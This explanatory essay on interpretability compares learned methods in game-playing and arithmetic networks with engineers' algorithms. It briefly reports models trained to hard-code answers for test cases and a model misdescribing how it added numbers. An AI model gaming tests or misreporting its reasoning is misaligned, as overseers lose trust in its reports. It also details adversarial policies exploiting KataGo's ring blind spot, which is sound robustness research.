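Researchers can give the network more time by showing it the same board repeatedly and ignoring the moves it outputs. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six such steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%. During these steps, the planned routes became longer and matched the network's later moves better. In levels the network solved only with the extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

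The network also gains time on its own. Early in a level it sometimes walks in a circle, even though each step slightly reduces its reward. Its plans were worse than usual at the start of these circles and improved about 60% faster than at comparable moments. Giving it six thinking steps beforehand removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, they often waited instead of circling.

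### Which parts of engine search have evidence

The evidence that the network compares branches is good in Sokoban, where removing certain connections stops it from choosing between two routes. The evidence is weaker in Leela. Leela's move probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one of two equally likely moves makes the other more likely. Cruz's experiment therefore shows that each move gets support from its own follow-up, but not that the network scores the resulting positions and compares them. Lin and colleagues report what they call parallel reasoning in Leela and relate it to the design of the output, which scores each move from the squares where it starts and ends.

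The evidence that the networks back up values is partial in both games. In Leela, information travels from later moves to the first move, but it could be a score or only a sign that a good follow-up exists. Minimax also needs a step that finds the opponent's best reply. Cruz found no significant direct effect from patching the square of the opponent's reply when that square differed from the player's squares, though probes suggested that the network contains some information about replies. The puzzles may hide this step because Jenner and colleagues chose ones with an obvious reply.

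Sokoban has no opponent, so a value would only have to travel back along the route. Positive and negative numbers in the network travel this way, and Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function. But the numbers don't reflect the length of a route, even though each step reduces the reward. The network usually picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues did not find a separate value for each plan and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing such values.

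Only the Sokoban network shows anything like pruning; the Leela studies don't report any. The Sokoban network drops a route that runs into an obstacle, whereas alpha-beta drops a move once a score proves it can't be the best. Dropping a route also doesn't save the network any computation.

There is good evidence of variable depth in Sokoban networks but none in Leela, which passes every position through the same 15 layers. A Sokoban network extends its planned route by only a few squares each time its layers run, so walking in a circle gives it time to plan further ahead, much as extra time lets an engine search deeper. However, in the 2024 study, the number of thinking steps a level needed did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard route-finding program, had to explore.

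### Familiar patterns as a rival explanation

Leela might choose the knight sacrifice because it recognises the arrangement of pieces, without working through the moves. The mating square would be part of the stored pattern, so patching it would still affect Leela's output, and a probe could still predict the follow-up move. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

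Excluding puzzles that a smaller network solves does only a little to rule out specialised patterns, because that network has 390,000 weights and Leela has nearly 300 times as many, which leaves room for far more patterns. The test on the piece-movement heads is better evidence, because it suggests that Leela calculates the effects of a piece on its future square using the same heads that follow that piece's moves elsewhere. L12H12 also responds to similar arrangements of moves whether they come early or late in a line, which suggests a general mechanism. But its dependence on checkmates and on particular arrangements is what we would expect from a collection of specialised patterns.

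Testing networks on unfamiliar positions could help separate the two explanations. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) tested a different chess network, with 270 million weights, on positions very unlike its training data. The network still chose legal moves consistently and found good moves in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, it adapted to some extent but did worse than programs that search explicitly. These results count against simple memorisation, but a network could also handle new positions by combining small patterns. A more direct test would repeat the patching experiments on Leela, using constructed positions whose winning combinations resemble nothing in its training games.

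The case against stored patterns is stronger in Sokoban. The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by making the extension filters 1.4 times as strong, which keeps long routes from fading. The change worked as their account of the mechanism predicts, and memorizing whole levels could not explain it. The filters are simple local rules, so this network can form a plan by applying many small patterns repeatedly.

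### What the networks learned from

Leela's network may have learned to look ahead partly from a search algorithm that engineers wrote. The full Leela program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more often and usually plays the one it has visited most. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied was trained to predict how often an earlier version's search had visited each move. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a larger Leela network as only imitating such recorded statistics.

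These records contain the results for each first move but not the lines that the search explored, so the network could not have copied the search's steps. It had to find its own way to predict the results, as the Hex network did when it learned to recognise connections. The records also do not explain the forgotten puzzles, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on those positions, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average.

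The Sokoban network is a better example of convergence, because it learned from rewards and never received the results of a search. Its design helped, since a grid of activations with filters between neighbouring squares suits a method that extends routes one square at a time. Running the same layers repeatedly may matter less, as Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network that doesn't do this. The method these networks learned resembles bidirectional search, which engineers use to find routes to a known goal. Bidirectional search is missing from a catalogue based on chess engines because they normally search forward from the current position.

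## Connected groups and liberties in Go networks

A chess or Sokoban program can look up each piece separately, but a Go program also has to work out which stones are connected, because a player captures connected stones all at once. Engineers have an exact method for this. The strongest Go networks seem to rely on a different method, which works in nearly every game but fails when stones form a large ring.

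In Go, two players place black and white stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

### The exact routine

A hand-built engine finds a group by spreading from stone to stone until it reaches nothing new:

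1. Mark any stone of the group and put it on a list.
2. Take a stone off the list and look at its four neighbours.
3. If a neighbour is an unmarked stone of the same colour, mark it and add it to the list. If it is an unmarked empty point, mark it and count one liberty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Suppose eight black stones form a square ring around one empty point, with no other stones nearby. The search starts at the top left corner and spreads both ways round the ring. One branch marks the bottom right corner, and the other stops there because it is already marked. Four of the stones touch the empty centre, but the search counts it only once. In total, the search counts eight stones and 13 liberties, 12 outside the ring and one inside.

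The marks are essential here. Each stone has two empty neighbours, so adding these up gives 16, with the centre counted four times. A search that kept no marks and only avoided going straight back to the previous stone would work on a line of stones, but it would go round the ring forever.

### What KataGo receives as input

Most of the evidence concerns KataGo, a free program that David Wu introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo learns by playing itself and combines tree search with a convolutional network, which processes the board using small filters. Wu also gave the network several quantities that ordinary code computes exactly:

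- which stones belong to groups with one, two or three liberties
- which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long chase across the board in which each move forces the next
- which moves catch the opponent in a ladder
- which areas are safe even if their owner never plays another move

These inputs can't count as rediscovered because the network is given them, just as a chess network is given the positions of the pieces. In KataGo, only liberty counts above three could qualify. The network in *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) received counts up to eight. AlphaZero learned Go without such inputs, so its replications, such as Leela Zero, are a better place to look for learned liberty counts.

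### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program to beat it. This attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. As its results improved, it moved from early versions of KataGo to stronger ones, and then to ones that used more search.

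The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers then forbade such passes and trained another attacker, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search.

More search made KataGo lose less often, but the attacker still won most games. Programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. The attacker won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, in 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at a million, and it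 still chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. In a typical win, it starts with a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds this group, and the surrounding stones link up into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find.

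People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it from the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the team's own summary, lists ELF OpenGo and Fine Art among the programs with a similar weakness. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

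### What the network may compute instead

Wu proposed an explanation in a discussion of the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's filters cover three by three points, so each one passes information only between neighbouring points. The network could pass a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's own liberties. In a line of four stones on an open board, the stones have 3, 2, 2 and 3 liberties, so the total goes from 3 to 5 to 7 to 10, which is correct.

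A ring has no last stone at which the total can stop. Suppose White has filled all but two of the outside points around the eight-stone ring, so Black has three liberties including the centre. Even if the centre is counted only once each time round, the running total reaches 3 after eight steps, 6 after sixteen and 9 after twenty-four, so the group would look safe when it is three moves from capture. Wu thinks real networks handle rings this small, because a few layers can recognise the whole shape and such rings are common. The problem would arise with large rings, which Wu estimates are at risk in fewer than one game in a thousand, too few to make an exact method worth learning.

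If Wu is right, KataGo has learned a shortcut that programmers regard as a bug. Wu points out that programmers can easily leave the record of visited points out of a search. The resulting code is shorter and works on branching shapes, but it fails on loops. In the catalogue's terms, this is faulty board bookkeeping.

The best evidence that rings matter comes from pairs of nearly identical positions. Wang and colleagues took positions with a large ring and changed one or two stones to break it. They chose changes that didn't affect the best next move or any group's liberties or safety. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions in a pair very differently.

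The researchers then compared the activations for these pairs. At layer 26, two or three of the network's 256 channels differed across the whole board, but not in a control where the ring was already broken before the change. Training KataGo on ring positions altered the same channels. These results link the channels to rings but don't show that they contain a liberty count, and the researchers did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo's output changed. They also warn that the fault may begin in an earlier layer.

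Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation but had no direct confirmation of the mechanism. A simple miscount is also hard to reconcile with KataGo's inputs. KataGo often predicted a win until one move before the capture, when the ring had very few liberties left and the input included the exact number. The network's own inflated count may outweigh that number. The network may also rate the ring as safe for another reason, such as that a closed ring usually surrounds secure territory.

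Varying the length of the ring while keeping its liberties the same could help separate these possibilities. If a total is circulating around the ring, it can complete fewer laps of a longer ring in the same number of layers, so the longer ring should look less safe. An explanation based on territory doesn't predict this difference.

Rings may also be only the most reliable case of a wider problem. Partway through its training, the attacker beat versions of KataGo that used no search by capturing large groups that mostly weren't rings. It surrounded them with many stones that KataGo could have captured immediately, and KataGo failed to detect that its own group was running out of liberties. This strategy almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search.

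### Convolution or self-play

If the fault came from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that can connect distant points directly might avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with attention, a design called a vision transformer. They kept KataGo's inputs and trained the new network from scratch on games it played against itself.

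The transformer had the same weakness. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never played against it and is far too weak to win by ordinary play. An attacker trained further against the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

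They suggest self-play as the likely cause. When a program plays only against itself, its opponent has the same blind spots, so neither side learns to threaten a large ring or is punished for misjudging one. This is compatible with much of Wu's account. A transformer could also learn a count that keeps no record of visited points, if its training games rarely exposed the error. The transformer result is evidence against the claim that the fault requires small filters, but it does not show what either network computes.

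### Defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but attackers with further training found new versions of the strategy. In early 2024 the developers added positions from one of these attackers, which cut that attacker's win rate from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won 75% of its games.

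Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The table shows how attackers performed against the final version of each defence.

| Defence | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
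| Vision transformer | Not listed | 78% |

All these attackers still used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, since an amateur can defend against every version by capturing the inner group in time. If KataGo had learned the exact routine in training, the new rings should have been no harder for it than the old ones. Instead, the networks seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring.

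One attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to rings. It won 91% of games at 512 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network by getting KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so this is another case in which it made a mistake despite receiving the exact fact.

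*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network alternating convolution with attention greatly reduces the success of the original attack. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust but still vulnerable on a set of existing ring positions. That test is easier than facing an attacker trained specifically against the network, and attackers of that kind defeated the other defences. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month, so their results don't establish how vulnerable today's versions are.

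### Could an auditor have predicted the ring?

An auditor comparing KataGo with the exact routine could have asked what would go wrong if each part of the routine were missing. The list keeps the search going until it has covered the whole group, so a network without an equivalent might fail on very long groups. The marks prevent double counting, so a network without them might fail on empty points that touch several stones, and on rings. The auditor would then have had three kinds of position to test, including rings, which KataGo does misjudge.

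The test would also have needed little computation. An auditor could have built a few pairs of positions, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other, and compared the network's estimates. Each estimate takes a single pass through the network, whereas training the ring attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor.

This is much easier to see in hindsight. Wu knew both the exact routine and the network, and had already supplied liberty counts because Go programs sometimes misjudged very large groups, yet described the trouble with rings as intuitive "in retrospect". Wang and colleagues learned of it only after training the attacker, although enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo for more than three years. The errors known at the time pointed to large groups in general. To suspect rings in particular, an auditor would have had to ask what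 the marks were for.

Even an auditor who had found a misjudged ring might reasonably have treated the error as a curiosity, because large rings are so rare in normal games. The attacker showed that the error was serious, since an opponent can create the ring on purpose and win with it, even when KataGo searches deeply.

The discovery did not come from inspecting activations. Wang and colleagues compared layers only after they knew which positions to compare. In the forum discussion, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network mentioned that another group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress. Training opponents required no hypothesis about groups, and it also revealed the early pass and the two-stone gift, which the group-search routine would not have suggested.

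## What the cases share and why networks depart from engineers' methods

The table below compares the seven cases. Some have more than one verdict because the results differed between networks or between parts of the method.

| Case | Engineer's method | What researchers looked for | Strongest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object masks | Simplified collision bodies | Filled-in notches | Matching errors | Different method with a similar error |
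| Mass on a spring | Approximate time-stepping rules | The matrix that each rule computes | Intervention | Different method: an exact update |
| Video models | Explicit motion variables and collision checks | Speed, direction and contact | Intervention, for direction only | Different method for motion; undecided for contact |
| Othello and moving discs | A stored state that a programmer can edit | Board contents and disc positions | Intervention | Convergence on the board; different method for the discs |
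| Chess and Hex evaluation | A weighted sum of hand-written terms | Material, king safety, threats and connections | Probes for the terms, intervention for a few ingredients | Convergence on some quantities; imitation in early Stockfish networks; undecided for the sum |
| Look-ahead | Tree search with pruning | Future moves and competing plans | Intervention, plus a mechanism traced in the weights for Sokoban | Convergence on route-finding in Sokoban; undecided in Leela |
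| Groups in Go | An exact search through connected stones | Misjudged groups | Errors on nearly identical positions | Probably a different method |

Networks often contain the quantities that engines compute, but there is little sign that they use the engines' time-saving approximations. The clearest matches are in representing the contents of the Othello board and in a method of finding routes in Sokoban, and an engineer could use either without losing accuracy.

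### Limited capacity or training

A network with few weights or little training might produce an approximation because it can't represent anything better. This fits the object masks, whose notches were most filled in early in training. Gizdov and colleagues add that a shape close to its convex hull takes fewer vertices to describe. In their first study, small networks filled in notches more than large ones did, and the networks remained less responsive to changes in notches even with extended training. But in their later, larger study, even the smallest network eventually represented notches in finer detail than people do.

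In other cases, networks came closer to the engineer's quantities when they were larger or trained for longer. When Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers on the practice task y = wx, w became readable quite abruptly above a certain network size. They suggest that a larger network is more likely to start training with some part that can develop into a good representation of w. They conclude that larger networks are easier to interpret for their purposes. AlphaZero's chess terms and the Hex patterns appeared only as training progressed.

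These results are compatible because each shortcut in the catalogue combines a quantity with a known error. In the cases so far, the error was largest when training was short or the network was small, and the quantity was clearest when training was long or the network was large. The rings in Go are an exception, since KataGo misjudges them even after very long training.

### Whether the task needs the engineer's variable

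Most of the networks that Brodjian and colleagues studied already predict almost as well as possible. The researchers therefore argue that a larger network would not need to represent distinctions that are unnecessary for prediction. This fits the results for both the Othello variants and the moving discs. The discs became easier to edit when the network could not predict the next viewpoint.

Even when a task needs a variable, the network may store it in a form no engineer would choose. For example, when the moving discs vanish for several frames, the network has to keep track of their positions until they reappear. This was the only main version of that world where a nonlinear probe did clearly better on the trained network than on an untrained one. But both probe-based edits failed, with Edit Index scores of +0.02 and −0.09, while the inverse map reached +0.51. The positions must be in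 the network somewhere, but apparently not as coordinates that a probe can find and change.

It also matters how often the task needs the variable. An engineer's routine has to work on every legal position, whereas training weights positions by how often they come up. The large rings that KataGo misjudges are rare.

### Whether the data or inputs already contain the method

The training data alone explain some matches. The early Stockfish networks agreed with the hand-written formula because they learned from its scores. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* raises a similar concern about interpretability research, that networks trained on human data or labels may contain human concepts only because people put them there. AlphaZero avoids this problem because it learned through self-play. The networks trained on the spring data also had no approximation to copy, since those data were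 exact.

But a network given an engineer's result won't necessarily use it well. KataGo, for example, receives exact liberty counts and still makes mistakes with rings.

### Whether skipping work saves anything

Many engineering shortcuts save time by skipping calculations. Suppose a game contains 100 objects and 90 are asleep. The engine updates only the other 10. If it would otherwise check every pair for contact, it can also skip the pairs in which both objects are asleep, since neither has moved. That removes 90 × 89 / 2 = 4,005 of the 4,950 pairs.

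Now suppose a dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, predicts the same scene. With three numbers for each object's position and three for its velocity, it has 600 inputs and 600 outputs. If there is one layer of 1,000 units in between, each prediction takes

600 × 1,000 + 1,000 × 600 = 1,200,000 multiplications.

When 90 objects are at rest, 270 of the inputs are zero, but the processor multiplies them by their weights anyway. Large networks don't skip unnecessary work either. The video encoders divide a clip into 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 patches, and every attention head compares about 2.5 million pairs of patches, whether the clip shows a crowd or an empty room. Skipping scattered multiplications usually doesn't help much on the chips that run these networks, because they get their speed from processing large blocks of numbers at once.

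A sleep rule would need activations for the threshold and the counter, and it would cause an error whenever a slow object should have kept moving. Training on accurate data therefore does not favor the rule in a dense network. If such a network did have one, the most likely source would be training data from an engine. This is a prediction, since none of the seven cases included a test for a sleep rule.

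Shortcuts that shorten a description could help a network, because each layer has a limited number of activations and a shorter description leaves room for other information. A polygon with 12 corners takes 24 numbers to describe, while its bounding box takes 4. Two weights on a pulley can be described by one height instead of two. Networks therefore seem more likely to converge on collision bodies and constraints than on sleeping objects, although the evidence so far is limited. The video encoders that Joseph and colleagues studied used dozens of dimensions for a direction of motion that an engine stores in two numbers, so they apparently had spare capacity.

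A standard network's fixed number of layers also limits how many steps it can take in sequence. This favours methods that do many small calculations in parallel, like the local rules a network may use to track the Othello board.

The limit also leads to mistakes that an engine could easily correct. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's own estimate of the result was better after the correct move than after the move it preferred. An engine could try both moves and compare the estimates, but the network has to choose a move in a single pass.

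Some networks can vary how much they compute. The Sokoban network in the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues does this by walking in circles. It loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for finishing a level. Each step gives it the equivalent of nine more layers of computation, so a circle of four steps adds 36 layers and loses 0.4 points. This penalty means that training also discourages the network from computing for longer than a level requires.

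Other designs make computation depend more directly on the input. An early-exit network stops when an intermediate layer gives a confident enough answer. In a mixture-of-experts network, a small router sends each part of the input to a few of many blocks of weights. Usually every part goes to the same number of blocks, so a resting object takes as much computation as a moving one. But if the router can let parts of a scene skip a layer, the network could save computation by skipping resting objects, and such a network would be a good place to look for a learned sleep rule.

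### How networks add

Addition is a useful comparison from outside games because most people know the standard method of adding one column at a time from the right and carrying. Much of the research concerns modular addition, in which totals wrap round, so that 7 + 8 = 3 on a twelve-hour clock. A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total exceeded 12.

In 2023, Nanda and others found that small transformers use rotations instead, according to the summary by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. The network places each number on a circle. In the clock example, 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 at 240. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which is the same as 90 degrees, the position of 3. By this account, the network works with sines and cosines and combines them using the identities

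cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

One circle isn't enough when there are many numbers, because neighbours nearly coincide. Suppose a network scores each of 59 numbers by the cosine of its angle from the right answer. The right answer scores 1 and the next number 0.994. On another circle, where every angle is 20 times as large, that neighbour scores −0.53. Nanda's networks used three to eight circles. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tested a similar structure by altering a network's activations. Keeping only the average and five of these periodic patterns in one layer preserved the solution, and they were also necessary.

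Later in 2023, Zhong and others reported that changing the attention mechanism could lead to a second algorithm, which they called the "pizza". They called Nanda's the "clock". The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. In the example, the average lies at 225 degrees, and doubling that gives 450 again. But if the two points are far apart, their average is near the centre of the circle, where its direction is hard to read.

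In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are different algorithms. They re-examined networks that Zhong's group had released. They grouped the units by circle and found the flat disc of the pizza algorithm in both kinds of network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A network that received the two numbers side by side formed a doughnut-shaped pattern in four dimensions, which they treat as a more general version of the disc.

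McCracken and colleagues describe all these networks as using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory. In the exact form, a number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that fits every circle. At this level of description, the networks are alike and resemble a known mathematical method, though their detailed calculations may differ. Whether the game networks resemble engineers' methods also depends on the level of description. The Sokoban network resembles bidirectional search in outline, but it carries out the search with a set of competing filters, which a programmer would be unlikely to do.

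Large language models also combine partial answers. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that one of the company's models added numbers along parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other computing its last digit exactly. For 47 + 38, an estimate in the eighties and a last digit of 5 are enough to give 85. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described the schoolbook method instead.

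*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces sums in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to 28 neurons in one layer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the mechanism as several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives only the last digit, and the others help narrow down the rest. Llama uses the same mechanism for months and weekdays, where a circle of 12 or 7 might seem more natural. Interventions on these features worked only when the researchers scaled them up tenfold, which they think suggests that the features may not fully control the answer.

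Parts of the schoolbook method for addition also appear. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a language model's activations for the same digit differ according to the carry from the column to the right. But the model writes the leftmost digit first, so it can't simply follow the schoolbook order, which starts from the right. The first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the inputs, since 4,567 + 5,432 = 9,999 but 4,567 + 5,433 = 10,000. *Close enough?* (2026) cites an account by Wen and others of the resulting errors, in which noise in sums of ten-digit numbers can push an internal carry signal over a boundary and make a digit wrong by one. This could not happen with an exact carry.

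The structure a network learns can also depend on training details unrelated to arithmetic. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained only on addition, whether the circles form depends on how the text is split into tokens. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the outcome varies with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

### What a histogram of weights can show

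Researchers found periodic patterns in the weights of networks trained on modular addition. In *Is the end of insight in sight?*, Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025) found almost no trace of physics in the weights of a network they had trained to predict the flow of a thin gas past an array of cylinders. The network was physics-informed, meaning that its training penalised violations of physical laws as well as errors against simulated data.

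A conventional solver updates each point on a grid from its neighbours, so the non-zero entries of its matrix lie close to the diagonal. Tucny and colleagues thought a trace of this pattern might appear in the trained network. Instead, the weights in the deepest layer were distributed almost like a bell curve around zero. The difference was small but measurable, with an excess kurtosis between −0.65 and −0.5, compared with 0 for a bell curve and −1.2 for a flat distribution. They conclude that networks and conventional simulations can reach the same predictions through fundamentally different internal representations.

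That may well be true, but a histogram is weak evidence for it, because it shows how many weights have each value and not where they are. Shuffling the 10,000 weights between two layers of 100 units would destroy whatever those weights computed but leave the histogram unchanged. The histogram does rule out a simple neighbour-to-neighbour matrix, which would have at most 298 non-zero entries and therefore a huge spike at zero. But there was little reason to expect such a matrix here, because the network receives the coordinates of one point at a time, so its units don't correspond to places in the gas.

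In an earlier version of the paper, Tucny and colleagues also argued that multiplying such matrices together gives another effectively random matrix, so studying several layers at once would be unlikely to help. This argument, which the published version omits, assumes that the weights are unrelated to one another, and a histogram can't show whether they are.

Suppose the 10,000 weights start as independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. Training then assigns each row and column a plus or minus sign, adds 0.4 to every weight whose row and column signs match, and subtracts 0.4 from the rest. The histogram of the weights becomes only about 8% wider and stays closer to a bell curve than the gas network's histogram. Yet the matrix now amplifies one combination of inputs about 42 times, whereas before training it amplified none by much more than 20 times.

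Tucny and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their training choices make the weights harder to relate to the physics. They rescaled the velocities in a way that removed their physical direction, and they used a penalty that encourages the network to use many weights instead of a few.

The Sokoban study shows that researchers can find a mechanism in a network's weights once they know what the units represent. Taufeeque and colleagues could recognise the route-extending filters because they already knew which direction each channel stood for. To check these labels, they edited the channels for box movement, and in 86.3% of cases the network switched to a move they had chosen. Tucny and colleagues didn't probe the gas network's activations or intervene on them, so it is still unclear whether the network computes anything a physicist would recognise.

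## Whether a list of engineering shortcuts helps an auditor

An auditor who opens an unfamiliar network doesn't know what its activations stand for. The catalogue might provide a starting point, by suggesting quantities to look for and errors to test. The procedure would go like this:

1. Choose an entry that could matter for the network's task.
2. Name the quantity that the shortcut needs.
3. Predict the shortcut's characteristic error, and write down which result would count against it.
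4. Test the network on pairs of inputs for which the shortcut and an exact method give different answers.
5. Train a probe to read the quantity, and train the same probe on an untrained network.
6. Change the quantity inside the network and check whether the output changes as predicted. Make equally large changes in random directions as a control.
7. Test rival methods that would cause a similar error.

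### The collision body in a warehouse robot

Suppose a robot arm moves parcels in and out of crates. A network receives a camera image and a planned movement, and warns if the arm is going to hit something. If it warns, the robot cancels the movement. All figures for this robot are invented.

The auditor chooses the collision body from the list. An engine that uses convex hulls needs the distance from the arm to an object's hull, which reaches zero as soon as the arm enters a hollow. The auditor therefore predicts that the network will warn of a collision whenever the arm reaches into an open-fronted crate, even if it touches nothing. If the warnings stop for wide openings, that is evidence against the network using a hull, because a hull fills openings of any width.

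To test this, the auditor prepares 200 pairs of scenes. The arm makes the same movement in both scenes of a pair, but in one a board closes the front of the crate. The network warns of a collision for 96% of the closed crates and 70% of the open ones. It makes the predicted error, though less consistently than an engine with hulls would.

Next, the auditor trains one probe to read the distance to the hull and another to read the distance to the nearest real surface, using scenes where the two distances differ. The hull probe has an R² of 0.90 on the trained network and 0.55 on an untrained one. The real-surface probe has an R² of 0.60 on the trained network and 0.50 on the untrained one. The auditor then intervenes on scenes with the arm inside an open crate, raising the hull distance in the activations from zero to 30 centimetres. The warning rate falls from 70% to 15%, while random changes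 of the same size lower it only to 66%.

Other methods could still explain the error. A margin of 5 centimetres around every surface would keep an arm 10 centimetres wide out of openings narrower than 20 centimetres, and a blurred outline would also close narrow openings. But the robot refuses even openings of 60 centimetres, which neither method would close. The network might also have learned that reaching into a crate usually ends badly, if the arm rarely did so safely in the training data. The auditor can check this with an object that doesn't look like a crate, such as a horseshoe-shaped machine part.

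The repair depends on where the error came from. If the training scenes came from a simulator that uses hulls, the developers should change the simulator's collision bodies. If they came from recordings of real arms, the developers need more recordings of arms in hollows. The auditor can also test whether the robot also uses hulls to judge if a parcel will rest on a shelf, because it may then let go of an L-shaped parcel that has nothing under it.

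### The argument for the list

The case for using the catalogue in this way runs roughly as follows:

1. Networks often use the methods that engineers use.
2. A list of those methods narrows an auditor's search.
3. If a network uses a listed method, the method's known errors predict where the network will fail.
4. **So** a list of engineering methods helps an auditor find failures.

Premise 1 is the weakest, because the networks in the seven cases shared quantities with the engines more often than they shared approximations. The catalogue of shortcuts is therefore a better guide to what a probe might find in a network than to how the network works.

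Premise 2 has some support from audits of language models. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour and gave an AI agent tools for discovering it. One group of models cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the answers in the test cases. The output of one tool showed that these models were representing the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with thinking of the right one. A list of shortcuts supplies hypotheses to check, but it narrows the search usefully only if it contains the right one.

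Premise 3 is reasonable if the match is close. A network that only approximates a method may avoid some of the method's errors and add others. A departure from an exact method can be just as informative, as with the rings in Go.

The conclusion can hold without premise 1, because an auditor can test for a known error without knowing what happens inside the network. The robot's refusal to reach into open crates is a fault whether it comes from a hull or from a gap in the training data. Used this way, the catalogue is a source of test cases, and a wrong guess wastes only the time it takes to run the test. Looking inside the network matters more when the auditor wants to repair the fault or work out which untested inputs it affects.

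### How much each result should change an auditor's mind

Bayes' rule shows how far a positive result should raise an auditor's confidence. The figures here are also invented. Suppose the auditor starts with a 30% probability that a network uses some shortcut. A probe for the shortcut's quantity succeeds 95% of the time if the network uses the shortcut. It also succeeds 80% of the time if the network doesn't, because quantities such as speed and distance are useful for many purposes. After a success, the probability is

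(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 ≈ 34%.

An intervention is less likely to succeed by accident. For example, it might succeed 70% of the time if the network uses the shortcut and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

| Result | Chance if the network uses the shortcut | Chance if it doesn't | Probability afterwards (from 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe succeeds | 95% | 80% | 34% |
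| Probe fails | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Intervention succeeds | 70% | 10% | 75% |
| Intervention fails | 30% | 90% | 13% |

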